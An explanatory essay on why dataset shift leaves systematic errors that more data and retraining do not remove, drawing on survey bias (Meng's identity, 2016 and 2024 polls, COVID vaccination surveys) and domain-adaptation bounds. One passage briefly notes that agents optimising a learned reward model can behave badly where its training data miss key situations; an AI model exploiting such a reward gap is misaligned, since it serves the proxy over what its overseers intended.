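# Why dataset shift produces systematic errors that larger datasets and retraining leave in place

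## Dataset shift, systematic error and the argument in outline

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model is later applied to. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the function reproduces, as closely as possible, the outcomes in past records, such as which scans showed a tumour or which borrowers repaid. Developers then apply the function to new cases. They can count on the same accuracy only if the new cases follow the same distribution as the old records, meaning that each combination of input and outcome is equally common in both.

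In practice the match rarely lasts. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives some ordinary examples from medicine. A hospital replaces its records software, and the same facts arrive in a different format. Wealthier people move into the neighbourhood, and their illnesses differ from those of earlier patients. A celebrity announces a rare diagnosis, and patients who would otherwise have stayed at home come in to ask about it.

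Several writers on statistics and AI safety argue that part of the error caused by dataset shift has a fixed direction, so neither a larger dataset nor retraining (fitting the model again) removes it. They add that the problem is worse in reinforcement learning, where a system's actions shape its data. How much of this is true depends heavily on the kind of shift, error and additional data involved.

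### Types of shift

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define a shift as any difference between training and use in P(x, y), the joint distribution of the input x and the outcome y. This distribution can be factored as P(x) times P(y given x) or as P(y) times P(x given y), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, a software library for finding shifts in health data, treat covariate shift, prior shift (also called label shift) and concept shift as well established.

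Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night, but the training set contained few dark images.

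Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, while cases of each outcome look the same as before. Influenza causes the same cough in July as in January, but far fewer people who cough in July have it. In *Dataset Shift*, an MIT lecture on machine learning for healthcare, Kellis uses diagnostic testing under changing prevalence as the standard case. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, a patient with the symptom has a 50% chance of being ill. In a clinic where one in a hundred has it, the chance is about 8%. A model trained at the first clinic will still predict 50% at the second, and another million records from the first clinic will only make its estimate of that clinic's 50% more precise.

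Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and outcome. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary by region, so the correct label for the same bottle depends on where it is. Diagnostic criteria also change over time, and Kellis points out that the label "diabetes" in old hospital records may not mean what it means in newer ones.

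Usage varies between fields. Hodge and colleagues, for instance, use "concept shift" only when the inputs have stayed the same. Real cases rarely involve just one kind of change. When a model moves from one hospital to another, the imaging machines, the age of the patients and the treatment habits may all change at once.

### Random and systematic error

The terms "systematic error" and "random error" come from measurement. JCGM, the international committee for guides in metrology, defines systematic error as the component that, over repeated measurements, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". It defines the random component as varying unpredictably, and the average of that component over many repetitions is generally taken to be zero. Both occur in nutrition research. *Types of Measurement Error*, a page on dietary questionnaires from the US National Cancer Institute's Epidemiology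 and Genomics Research Program, describes systematic error as departing from the truth consistently in the same direction, so asking people again does not reduce it.

For a trained model, repeating the measurement means drawing a new training sample of the same size from the same source and fitting again. The fitted models scatter around their own average, and this scatter is the random error. The distance from that average to the truth is the bias. When the quantity of interest is a simple average of n independent records and the source is off by a constant amount, the two parts combine as follows:

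mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

The error in any single estimate is the bias plus that estimate's deviation from the average estimate. Squaring this error and averaging over all possible samples removes the cross term, because the deviations average to zero. This leaves the squared bias plus the average squared deviation. For a mean of n records, the average squared deviation is the variance of one record divided by n.

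Suppose a health service wants to know what share of a city's adults have raised blood pressure. The true figure is 50%, but the service uses clinic records, and the share among people who visit clinics is 55%. Its estimate therefore has a bias of 0.05. A yes-or-no variable with a mean near one half has a standard deviation of about 0.5 and a variance of about 0.25.

| Records (n) | Bias² | Variance / n | Mean squared error | Typical miss (its square root) |
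|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 | 0.002525 | 0.0502 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0025 | 0.00000025 | 0.00250025 | 0.0500 |

At 100 records the two parts are equal. At a million, bias makes up 99.99% of the total, and the typical error has levelled off at 0.05. This is the error floor, the error left when the sample grows without limit. A random sample of 100 adults would have a mean squared error of 0.0025, very slightly lower than that of the million clinic records.

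The large sample also makes the estimate look more accurate than it is. With 100 records, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 percentage points either side of the estimate and contains the true value in roughly 83% of samples. With a million records, it extends 0.1 percentage points either side of 55%, and the true value is a hundred standard errors away.

In prediction, unlike in averaging, the random error need not fall exactly as 1/n, and the bias can vary with the input. For example, a model may predict too high for young patients and too low for old ones. Each of these biases still has a consistent direction, and a larger sample does not remove it.

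Liu and colleagues' notation shows why such a floor exists. Training minimises the average loss over the n available records, which approaches the expected loss over the whole training source as n grows. The expected loss in the place of use is a different quantity, and increasing n does not in itself bring the model closer to minimising it. Kellis calls the general task "An Impossible Problem" without an assumption about what stays the same. In the worst case, every diagnosis in the new hospital is the opposite of what the old records would suggest.

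The two losses can still have the same minimiser. Enough old data will give the right answer in the new place too if only the inputs have shifted, every input that occurs in use also occurs in the old source, and the model can represent the true relation. Errors remain where one of these conditions fails, for example under misspecification, when the model cannot represent the true relation. Developers can sometimes correct for this by weighting each record by its density ratio, which is how many times more common its input is in use than in training.

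So "systematic" describes an error relative to a data source, a model class and a learning rule. Changing any one of them may remove the error. Iowa State University, in teaching material on measurement, notes that the line between systematic and random error depends largely on what one knows. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a technical report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, retells a Second World War story that shows the role of the data source. Statisticians surveyed returning British bombers to decide where to add armour. Few of the aircraft had damage around the engines, because the ones hit there had not come back. Another thousand returning bombers would have shown the same gap. The statisticians corrected for this by changing the model. They assumed that hits fell more or less at random over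 the aircraft, and concluded that the armour belonged where the surviving planes had the fewest holes.

The learning rule also matters, including how developers choose between trained models. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) assembled eight tabular datasets, with up to about ten million training examples, and varied only the amount of training data. On several datasets, more data made simple neural networks better on familiar cases and worse on shifted ones. This happened when the experimenters selected networks by their scores on familiar validation data. Selecting by scores on shifted data helped.

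The choice of model class also affects error under shift. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested classifiers that model what the inputs of each class look like, instead of only the boundary between classes. Larger versions did better under shift on satellite images and online comments. On tissue slides, where training data were limited, a small version beat one 5.5 times its size. Changing the model class can therefore lower an error floor, but it does not solve the problem in general.

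### Three things people call "more data"

Advice to collect more data or retrain can mean three different things. One is to gather more records from the old source, which reduces random error but leaves systematic error unchanged, except in the favourable case of covariate shift described above.

The developer may instead collect fresh labelled data from the place of use, which changes the source of the data and is the natural remedy for most shifts. Kellis recommends retraining on the most recent data when new treatments have altered the relation between patients and outcomes. Such data can be hard to get. Kroll and Berzins observe that systems in operation rarely have a continuing supply of correct answers, that many commercial systems depend on large numbers of people to label operational data, and that the expense is a constant temptation to stop. Where local records are few, developers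 often borrow from other sites. According to *CTRL Your Shift* (2025), pooling these records raises the effective sample size but introduces an error that grows with the mismatch between sites and with the share of borrowed records.

Recent data also help only if the instrument that recorded them is sound. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, model each observation as the true value plus noise and an unobservable, slowly drifting bias. A procedure that ignores the drift converges to the true value plus the average drift, however much data it uses. In their simulations, the error grew as observations accumulated, while the usual diagnostic checks looked normal. Without drift, the error shrank as expected.

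Estimating from a sliding window of recent observations did not fix the error in the drifting case. If the drift grows by a fixed amount c per observation, the average of all n observations is off by about cn/2, and the average of only the latest ones is off by about cn. A window helps when the world has changed but does harm when the measuring device keeps drifting in the same direction. Zhang and Li's real example, a trend in the average colour of stars in a long-running sky survey, is weaker evidence than the simulation because it depends on the assumption that the true average stayed constant.

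Finally, the developer may retrain on data that the deployed model has influenced. When a model changes the thing it predicts, researchers call this performativity. Kroll and Berzins describe a system that recommends maintenance steps for a complex engine. Technicians follow the recommendations, their work enters the records, and the next version of the system learns from those records that successful repairs follow the recommended steps. If a quicker repair exists but nobody has tried it, the records don't include it. Such data can preserve the original mistake even though they are recent and come from the place of use.

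Hatherley sets out three updating methods (conventional, dynamic and continuous), which differ in how often developers update, how closely they monitor performance and whether they collect data all the time. These categories do not distinguish changes in the patient population from changes the model itself causes. Continuous updating may be the best protection against the former, but it may also be the quickest way to train a model on data shaped by its own effects.

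### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a system, usually called an agent, learns by acting. At each step it is in some state, such as a warehouse robot's position and sensor readings. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each possible new state depends on the old state and the action. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest total reward over time. Many methods also estimate a value function, which gives the total future reward expected from each state if the agent follows a given policy.

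In this setting, Hodge and colleagues separate changes in what the agent senses, such as nightfall, from changes in how the environment responds, such as tyres with less grip. The agent can also cause shift itself. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, explains in its textbook that the range of observations an environment produces depends on the agent's actions and history. Suppose the warehouse robot always takes the left-hand corridor. Its records contain thousands of trips down the left and none down the right, so its value estimate for the right-hand corridor is a guess. A thousand more trips under the same policy add no information about that corridor. If training then produces a policy that turns right, the robot enters states for which it has no data, even though nothing in the warehouse has changed.

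### The argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. A trained model reproduces the relation between inputs and outcomes in its training source, as far as its model class and learning rule allow.
2. In most lasting uses, inputs and outcomes follow a different joint distribution from the one in the training source.
3. Some of these differences produce errors with a consistent direction, and more data from the old source shrinks only the random error around them.
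4. Retraining on later data removes such an error only if the data cover the cases that matter in use and record their outcomes correctly.
5. A deployed model often influences which cases enter the later data and what outcomes they show, so that the needed cases or outcomes may be missing.
6. In reinforcement learning this influence is always present, because the policy selects the situations from which the agent learns.
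7. Therefore some errors from dataset shift survive both larger datasets and retraining, and reinforcement learning systems are more exposed to them than ordinary predictors are.

Different writers supply different links in the argument, and Kroll and Berzins come close to stating the first five. They hold that noise in individual records is manageable, because a model of the whole distribution can perform well even when single items are wrong. They define bias as "a systematic deviation in a model from reality", which can come from the way people collect data or from modelling choices, and they count change in the world over time as an important source. Their complaint about reinforcement learning is more general. They say such systems often do well in open environments but come with no meaningful guarantee of safety.

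Zhang and Li state the most severe form of premise 3, in which the error cannot be detected from the data alone. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a mathematical study of agents whose reward comes from a trained model, presents a version for reinforcement learning. The reward model can have low error on its training data and still lead to bad behaviour if those data leave out important situations.

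Premises 1 and 3 are hard to dispute as worded, because "some" makes them weak claims. The open question is how large the remaining errors are, which we cannot determine from formulas alone. Premise 5 depends on how strongly a model affects its surroundings. For example, a system that decides which patients get treatment changes their outcomes, but a weather forecast does not change the weather.

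The step from 6 to 7 is the most contestable. An agent that gathers on-policy data, meaning data from running the policy being trained, constantly gets new records of the situations it reaches, unlike a predictor fitted once to an archive. The agent can also explore. Kroll and Berzins recommend this to counter feedback, by occasionally taking an action that the current model rates as inferior to learn what happens. Exploration does little harm in a video game, but the premise is stronger in an intensive care unit or on a motorway, where exploration can injure someone.

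### The case for broad data

Opponents can accept the arithmetic but deny that it matters much. In their view, shift results mostly from narrow training sets. If the training data cover enough places, seasons, instruments and tasks, nearly all the inputs a model receives in use will resemble something in those data.

There is experimental support for this. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to infer a linear function from a few examples in the prompt. The training functions all lay within a set angle of one direction, and an angle of 180 degrees would have covered every possible function. Once the angle reached about 120 degrees, the networks did well on all test functions, including those outside the training range, so they had learned a general method without complete coverage.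 Linear functions are much simpler than hospital data, but a result on real records in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* points in the same direction. Recent foundation models, which are trained in advance on many different tables, gained more consistently from extra data than older versions did, even under difficult shifts.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), which argues for keeping specialised models, cites a proof by Azizian and Hasan that the choice of pretraining tasks involves a trade-off between robustness to shift and sample efficiency. A model pretrained on a broader range of tasks needs more examples to determine which task applies.

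Plaut gives the most direct reply in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from Berkeley. Plaut agrees that more varied training probably helps but denies that it can cover every situation in a general environment. For example, a robot might learn to make coffee on counters that hold only mugs and ingredients, then encounter a counter with a vase on it. Its training data would not determine whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Plaut concedes that adding vases to the training set would settle the matter for vases, but it would remain open for other objects people put on counters. How serious this is depends on how often a broadly trained system meets an object that nothing in its training bears on, which the example does not measure.

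Plaut's other reply is that the world keeps producing situations that did not exist during training. Kroll and Berzins illustrate this with the word "pandemic", which was a specialist's word in 2019 but which everyone used a year later. No collection of earlier text, however broad, would have reflected the usage of 2020, but a few months of new text would.

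## What very large unrepresentative surveys show

Surveys often estimate an average, which is the simplest form of learning from data. They are a good way to test whether a large sample can make up for an unrepresentative source, because an election or official count sometimes provides the true figure afterwards. Researchers can then measure the whole error, including the part that does not shrink as the sample grows.

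### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for this error. Take a population of N people, of whom n appear in the data, so that the data cover a share f = n/N. The sample average then differs from the population average by

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. If everyone would give the same answer, σ is zero and one respondent is enough. The square root depends only on coverage. It is zero when the data include everyone and about 10 when they include 1% of people. Meng calls the remaining factor, ρ, the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and a marker that equals 1 if the person is in the data and 0 otherwise. If a candidate's supporters respond to pollsters less often than other people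 do, ρ is negative and the poll underestimates the candidate's support.

The formula follows from algebra. The sample average equals the population average of each person's answer times the marker, divided by f. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance of marker and answer, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the marker's standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). The formula holds however people came to be in the data, but it assumes that they answered truthfully.

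In a simple random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and its typical size is 1/√(N − 1). Putting that into the formula gives a standard error of about σ/√n, which does not depend on the population size. When people select themselves, their behaviour determines ρ, and ρ need not be smaller in a larger population. The error, measured in random-sampling standard errors, is then ρ√(N − 1), which grows with the population for a given ρ.

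### Election polls

Researchers can't estimate ρ directly from the sample alone, because everyone in it has a marker of 1. After an election, they can estimate it using the result. Meng did this with the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a US survey with 64,600 respondents, and found that ρ was about −0.005 for supporters of Donald Trump.

Meng then applied this value to the 2016 polls as a whole, which by a rough guess had reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With f = 0.01 and an evenly split electorate, the error is −0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about −2.5 percentage points. The effective sample size is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same expected squared error. It is approximately

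f / (1 − f) / ρ² = 0.0101 / 0.000025 ≈ 400

If the correlation between supporting Trump and responding is −0.005, 2.3 million responses would estimate his support about as accurately as a random sample of 400 people. A small difference in response rates is enough to produce that correlation, such as 0.95% among Trump's supporters and 1.05% among everyone else.

The usual 95% confidence interval would extend less than 0.07 percentage points on either side of 47.5%, and the true 50% would lie about 76 standard errors away, much as with the million clinic records. The interval is so narrow because its formula uses only the number of recorded answers and their spread, neither of which reflects who is missing. Meng calls the resulting overconfidence, which grows with the size of the dataset, the big data paradox.

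ρ can change as a poll grows. If the pollsters invite ten times as many people and the two groups respond in the same ratio as before, the sample is still 47.5% for Trump. The square root falls, ρ rises to match, and the effective size stays at about 400. The error that remains is the same error floor that appears in the bias and variance formula.

The error floor disappears only when the data cover nearly the whole population. Meng compares an administrative dataset covering 80% of people with a 1% survey to which 60% respond. The large dataset is more accurate unless its correlation between inclusion and the measured outcome is about 26 times the survey's. Records on half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, are only as informative as a simple random sample of 400 when that correlation is 0.05.

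The election data also suggest that the defect was not due to chance alone. If ρ is similar in every state, a plot of relative error against the number of voters, both on logarithmic scales, should have a slope of 0.5. If the errors are due only to chance, the slope should be zero. Meng found a slope of 0.44 for Trump's vote share, with a standard error of 0.09, and 0.15 for Hillary Clinton's, with a standard error of 0.16. The same respondents thus gave a clearly biased average for Trump but no detectable bias of this kind for Clinton.

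Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024 on a survey of 60,000 people matched to the profile of US adults. Among confirmed voters, the correlation for Trump was −0.0030. Texas had 4,222 respondents and an effective sample size of 19, while Wyoming had 88 respondents and an effective sample size of 17. These effective sizes include respondents who did not vote, but that does not explain why they are so much smaller than the actual samples, since the typical error in Trump's state vote share was 13 points among all respondents and still 12 among confirmed voters.

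### Vaccination surveys

Researchers could also check survey estimates of COVID-19 vaccination against a true figure, because governments counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with the first doses recorded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The largest, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook, invited a daily random sample of active Facebook users. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse sampled addresses for which the bureau had a phone number or email. The smallest, Axios-Ipsos, used a panel recruited by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none.

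In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for India between May and September 2021, checking the Indian version of the Facebook survey and a telephone survey by the polling organisation CVoter against the government's vaccination records.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate of first-dose rate | Effective sample size | Source |
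|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, US | 250,000 a week | 17 points (mid-May 2021) | under 10 (April 2021) | Bradley and colleagues |
| Household Pulse, US | 75,000 a wave | 14 points (mid-May 2021) | under 750 (May 2021) | Bradley and colleagues |
| Axios-Ipsos, US | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points (mid-May 2021) | 859 (median) | Bradley and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |
| Facebook, India | 25,000 a week | 37 points (mean) | 2 (median) | Yang and colleagues |
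| CVoter, India | 2,700 a week | 14 points (mean) | 9 (median) | Yang and colleagues |

The official counts also contain errors, since some doses reach the register late or not at all. Bradley and colleagues therefore repeated their calculations with the CDC figure adjusted by 5% and 10% in either direction. Errors of that size are much too small to explain a 17-point gap. A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys they checked also missed the benchmark.

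Selection in the Facebook survey was probably worse in India than in the United States. Yang and colleagues conclude the opposite because the correlation, ρ, was lower in India (0.0038 against 0.0073 on average), but ρ also tends to be lower when a sample covers a smaller share of the population. Their average rates allow a more direct comparison. If respondents answered truthfully, vaccinated adults were about 4.7 times as likely as unvaccinated ones to be in the Indian sample, even after weighting, and about 1.6 times as likely to be in the American one.

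In the United States, the errors of the two large surveys grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to double digits in May. Bradley and colleagues point out that the errors could grow even if people's tendency to respond stayed the same, because the factors that determined who was vaccinated changed. Early in the year, vaccination depended largely on eligibility. Later, it depended more on personal choice, and people who choose vaccination may also be more willing to fill in a survey.

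### What the biased surveys measured well

The designers of the Facebook survey built it to detect local outbreaks and trends. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accept that it overestimated vaccination but object to judging it by one national average. A random sample of ten people cannot rank fifty states at all. In Reinhart and Tibshirani's simulation, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did on 27 March 2021, close to the survey's worst date, and 15,000 to 20,000 to do so in the summer.

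Yang and colleagues found the same pattern for other comparisons. Subtracting one estimate from another cancels the bias they share. The survey's median effective size was 10,113 for the week-to-week change in the US vaccination rate, compared with 15 for the rate itself. In India it was 1,922 for the change and 2 for the rate. For the gap between women and men in the United States, the effective size was 1,999, although the survey put the gap at 5 points when it was 7.

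Bradley and colleagues correctly object that the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. The median error in the weekly change was only 0.7 points, but the errors tended to go the same way, so over fourteen weeks they would add up to about 10 points. In Yang and colleagues' data, the total error rose by about that much, from 5 points to nearly 16. The survey was therefore useful for spotting a sudden change but poor for measuring progress over a season.

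### When weighting repairs a sample

Survey researchers usually give more weight to people from groups that the sample underrepresents before publishing averages. Whether this weighting removes the bias depends on why people are missing from the sample.

In a hypothetical city, 40% of adults are graduates, and 70% of graduates and 50% of other adults are vaccinated. The true vaccination rate is 58%, but a survey whose respondents are 80% graduates would give 66%. If the respondents in each group are typical of that group, weighting graduates down to 40% corrects the estimate to 58%. But if vaccinated people in both groups are twice as likely to respond as unvaccinated people, and the sample is still 80% graduates, the vaccinated share among respondents is 82% for graduates and 67% for others. The raw average is then 79% and the weighted average is 73%, so weighting removes less than a third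 of the error.

Real surveys look much more like the second case. In *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, von Glasenapp (2025) compared German surveys with official vaccination figures. For adults under 60, weighting improved 18 of 23 surveys, but the average error fell only from 11 points to 9. Some of the remaining error may come from unvaccinated people who said they were vaccinated, which weighting by age or education cannot correct.

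The Facebook survey did not weight on education or race, so better weights would probably have helped it. Household Pulse weighted on both and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. According to *Reasons for COVID-19 Non-Vaccination from 2021 to 2023*, under 10% of those invited to Household Pulse responded, yet a Census Bureau assessment found that weighting had corrected most of the resulting bias. The 14-point error shows that it had not done so for vaccination. In India, CVoter's weighted sample closely matched the census on age, sex, education and urban residence and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points.

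Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of Axios-Ipsos using only age and gender, two of the variables the Facebook survey weighted on. The Axios-Ipsos overestimate of vaccination rose by 1 point, to 2 points, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points in the same period. Neither large survey asked about party allegiance or weighted on whether people lived in rural areas, and both factors may be related to vaccination and to taking part in surveys.

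Outside information about the outcome can reduce bias that demographic weights leave in place. In Chooi's data, weights that included the 2024 presidential vote removed the bias against Trump, but they were available only after the election. Chooi also tried a correction that a pollster could have made in advance, using the correlation from 2016. It cut the typical error in Trump's state vote share from 13 points to 5.

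This worked because Trump's supporters were about as reluctant to respond in 2024 as in 2016. The German surveys show that such stability can't be assumed. Most of those conducted early in the vaccination campaign underestimated the vaccination rate, perhaps because they missed care-home residents and others who were vaccinated first. Most later ones overestimated it, so a correction estimated in the spring would have made the autumn figures worse. *nonprobsvy* (2025), a paper on software for correcting such samples, explains that most methods need known population totals to adjust towards.

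### From averages to predictive models

A predictive model can reproduce the same error at every value of its inputs. In the imaginary city, a model trained on the second sample to predict vaccination from education would predict rates of 82% for graduates and 67% for others, when the true rates are 70% and 50%. A test on held-out responses from the same survey would seem to confirm the wrong figures. If willingness to respond depended only on education, this would be covariate shift, and the model would learn the correct rates even though graduates were overrepresented.

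Groups often stay in the correct order, as they did in the surveys. If vaccinated people are twice as likely as unvaccinated people to respond in every group, the odds of vaccination among respondents double in every group, and the model still ranks graduates above others. In a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds, only the constant term is wrong, and knowing the true overall rate is enough to correct it. This correction no longer works if the ratio of the two response rates varies from group to group.

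Meng's identity also applies exactly to testing a finished model, with the model's loss on each person's case replacing that person's survey answer. If difficult cases are less likely to enter the test set, the measured loss is too low, and gathering more cases in the same way does not correct it.

The identity gives the error in an average, not how far a fitted model's parameters are from the right ones. Meng left predictions about individuals to a later paper and described the general extension beyond averages as an open problem. An effective sample size of 10 for the national vaccination rate therefore does not mean that a model trained on the same 250,000 responses is no better than one trained on 10.

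## Proofs about predictors trained on one distribution and used on another

Meng's identity covers averages. For predictors fitted to data from a source distribution, theorists prove bounds on the error over a target distribution, the one the predictor is used on. An upper bound guarantees that the error stays below some amount, while a lower bound proves that in at least one case the error is at least some amount.

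### When old data are enough

Suppose the shift is a covariate shift, the model class is correct and the largest density ratio is C. For least squares over a finite set F of candidate functions, a standard result, set out by Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, is that with probability at least 1 − δ

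squared error in use ≤ constant × C × log(|F| / δ) / n

Here the squared error is the average squared gap between the prediction and the true expected outcome. If C is 20, the developer needs 20 times as many records for the same guarantee, but the error still goes to zero as records are added, so shift alone doesn't make an error permanent.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, from a course at Columbia University, explains why the old and new distributions share a best function. At any single input, the true relation has the lowest expected loss, so it also has the lowest average loss however often each input occurs.

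Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that for many models with a fixed number of parameters the density ratio need not even be bounded. Ordinary maximum likelihood on source data has an excess loss proportional to

Tr(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n

where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of source and target. These measure how much one record from each distribution reveals about the parameters. No other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

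If a straight line through the origin is fitted to inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, then used on inputs spread evenly between −10 and 10, the average squared input is 100 times larger in use. The error is therefore 100 times what it would be after training on the same number of target records, though it still falls as 1/n. The fit works even though nine-tenths of the inputs in use fall outside the training range, provided the true relation is a straight line from −10 to 10.

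*When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli, 2026) extend this to models with infinitely many parameters. Both cover linear regression in which the input varies less in each successive direction, with the variance in direction k falling as k⁻ᵃ in the source and k⁻ᵇ in the target. The source and target share one regression function. When b − a is below 1, the best achievable error on the target from n source records falls as n to the power −2s / (1 + 2s − (b − a)), where a larger s means that the later directions matter less for prediction on the target.

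With s = 1 and no shift, the exponent is 2/3, and cutting the error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data. If the source varies less than the target in the later directions (b − a = −1), it takes 100 times as much. If the source varies more there (b − a = 0.5), it takes 18 times as much, so a shifted source can require less additional data than an unshifted one. The error has no floor in any of these cases.

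Under some conditions, error falls faster with sample size when source and target data are used together than when either is used alone. Shabanzadeh and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2, a small language model, which they trained first on educational web text and then on Python code. When the amount of web text grew along with the amount of code, the loss on code at first fell faster than with either kind of data alone. The advantage shrank when they trained for more passes over the code.

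### Why an upper bound cannot establish a floor

Writers often support the claim of permanent error with a bound for classifiers that Ben-David and co-authors proved in 2006 and 2010. In the version given by Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, the error in use is at most the sum of four terms:

- the lowest error in use that any classifier in the class achieves
- a term that grows with the complexity of the class and falls as 1/√n
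- twice the average difference between the old and new relations
- twice the distance between the old and new input distributions

Only the 1/√n term shrinks with more source data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) gives a similar bound that also allows for outcomes that are random given the input.

But a term can stay in an upper bound without staying in the error. In the straight-line example, the error goes to zero even though the distance between the two input distributions is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cases in which error provably remains have three causes: the relation between inputs and outputs has changed, some inputs never occur in training, or the model class is too simple.

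### The relation has changed

Suppose 20% of patients with a certain profile used to suffer a complication, and after a change in treatment 60% do. A model that learned the old risk perfectly still predicts 20%, so its predicted risk has a squared error of (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16, no matter how many old records it learned from.

New records are far more useful here. The average of n new outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.24/n, so two new patients give an error of 0.12, which is lower than any number of old patients can give. Pooling old and new data loses much of this advantage. With 9,000 old records and 1,000 new ones, the pooled estimate is 24% and its squared error is about 0.13, compared with 0.00024 for the new records alone.

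Shabanzadeh and colleagues fit a regression model to source data, then fit it again to target data with a penalty for moving away from the source estimate. In their general formula, too, any difference between the source and target relations remains in the error however many source records there are, and only target data can shrink it. Wu and colleagues also cite a result by Jagadeesan and co-authors that, in regression with data labelled for different objectives, the error falls more slowly once the dataset is large.

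### Some inputs never occur in training

If a kind of input never occurs in training, two functions that differ only on that input fit every possible training sample equally well. This problem did not arise with the straight line, because two lines through the origin that agree between −1 and 1 agree everywhere. A flexible model class contains many pairs of functions that agree on that range and differ outside it. Making a model more flexible therefore reduces misspecification but leaves more of its behaviour on unseen inputs undetermined.

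Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked whether a learner could get around this by also seeing unlabelled inputs from the target. They considered three conditions:

- covariate shift
- similar inputs, meaning that source and target give nearly the same probability to every region on which two classifiers in the class could disagree
- a shared classifier, meaning that one classifier in the class has low error in both places

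Earlier work had shown that learning is possible when the two distributions have similar inputs and one classifier works well on both. Ben-David and colleagues proved that learning can fail if either condition is missing, even under covariate shift.

The construction uses evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. Each classifier gives label 1 to every point below some cut-off and 0 to every point above it. Since the two sets of points alternate, any interval contains almost the same share of each, so the source and target inputs count as similar. Covariate shift also holds trivially, because no point occurs in both sets.

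The labels of the even points could now be all 1 or all 0, and both possibilities are consistent with every labelled source sample and every unlabelled target sample. Any classifier's errors under the two possibilities add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. So for every learning method and every pair of sample sizes, there is a labelling on which, with probability at least one half, the method's error is at least 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

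The proof of the other theorem places the whole target in a short stretch of the line that contains little of the source, and alternates source and target points there. Under either labelling, a single classifier then has low error on both distributions, because mistakes in that stretch add little to the source error. The learner still cannot tell which labelling is correct.

The bad labelling depends on the method, so the theorem rules out a guarantee without implying that methods usually fail. In most real tasks, neighbouring inputs also have similar labels, unlike the alternating points. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes a theorem by Ben-David and Urner in which their lower bound on the sample size still holds even though labels cannot change abruptly from one input to the next. In the abstract of their original paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, they report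 that even under very strong assumptions the necessary amount of data grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those data can be unlabelled target inputs, which are much cheaper than labels.

Ben-David and colleagues note that the phenomenon would not change if the missing inputs had a very small probability in training instead of zero. Strictly, the error would then have no floor, but learning would be very slow. If a kind of case makes up one in a million training records and one in ten cases in use, C is at least 100,000, and a training set of a million records has a 37% chance of containing no such case.

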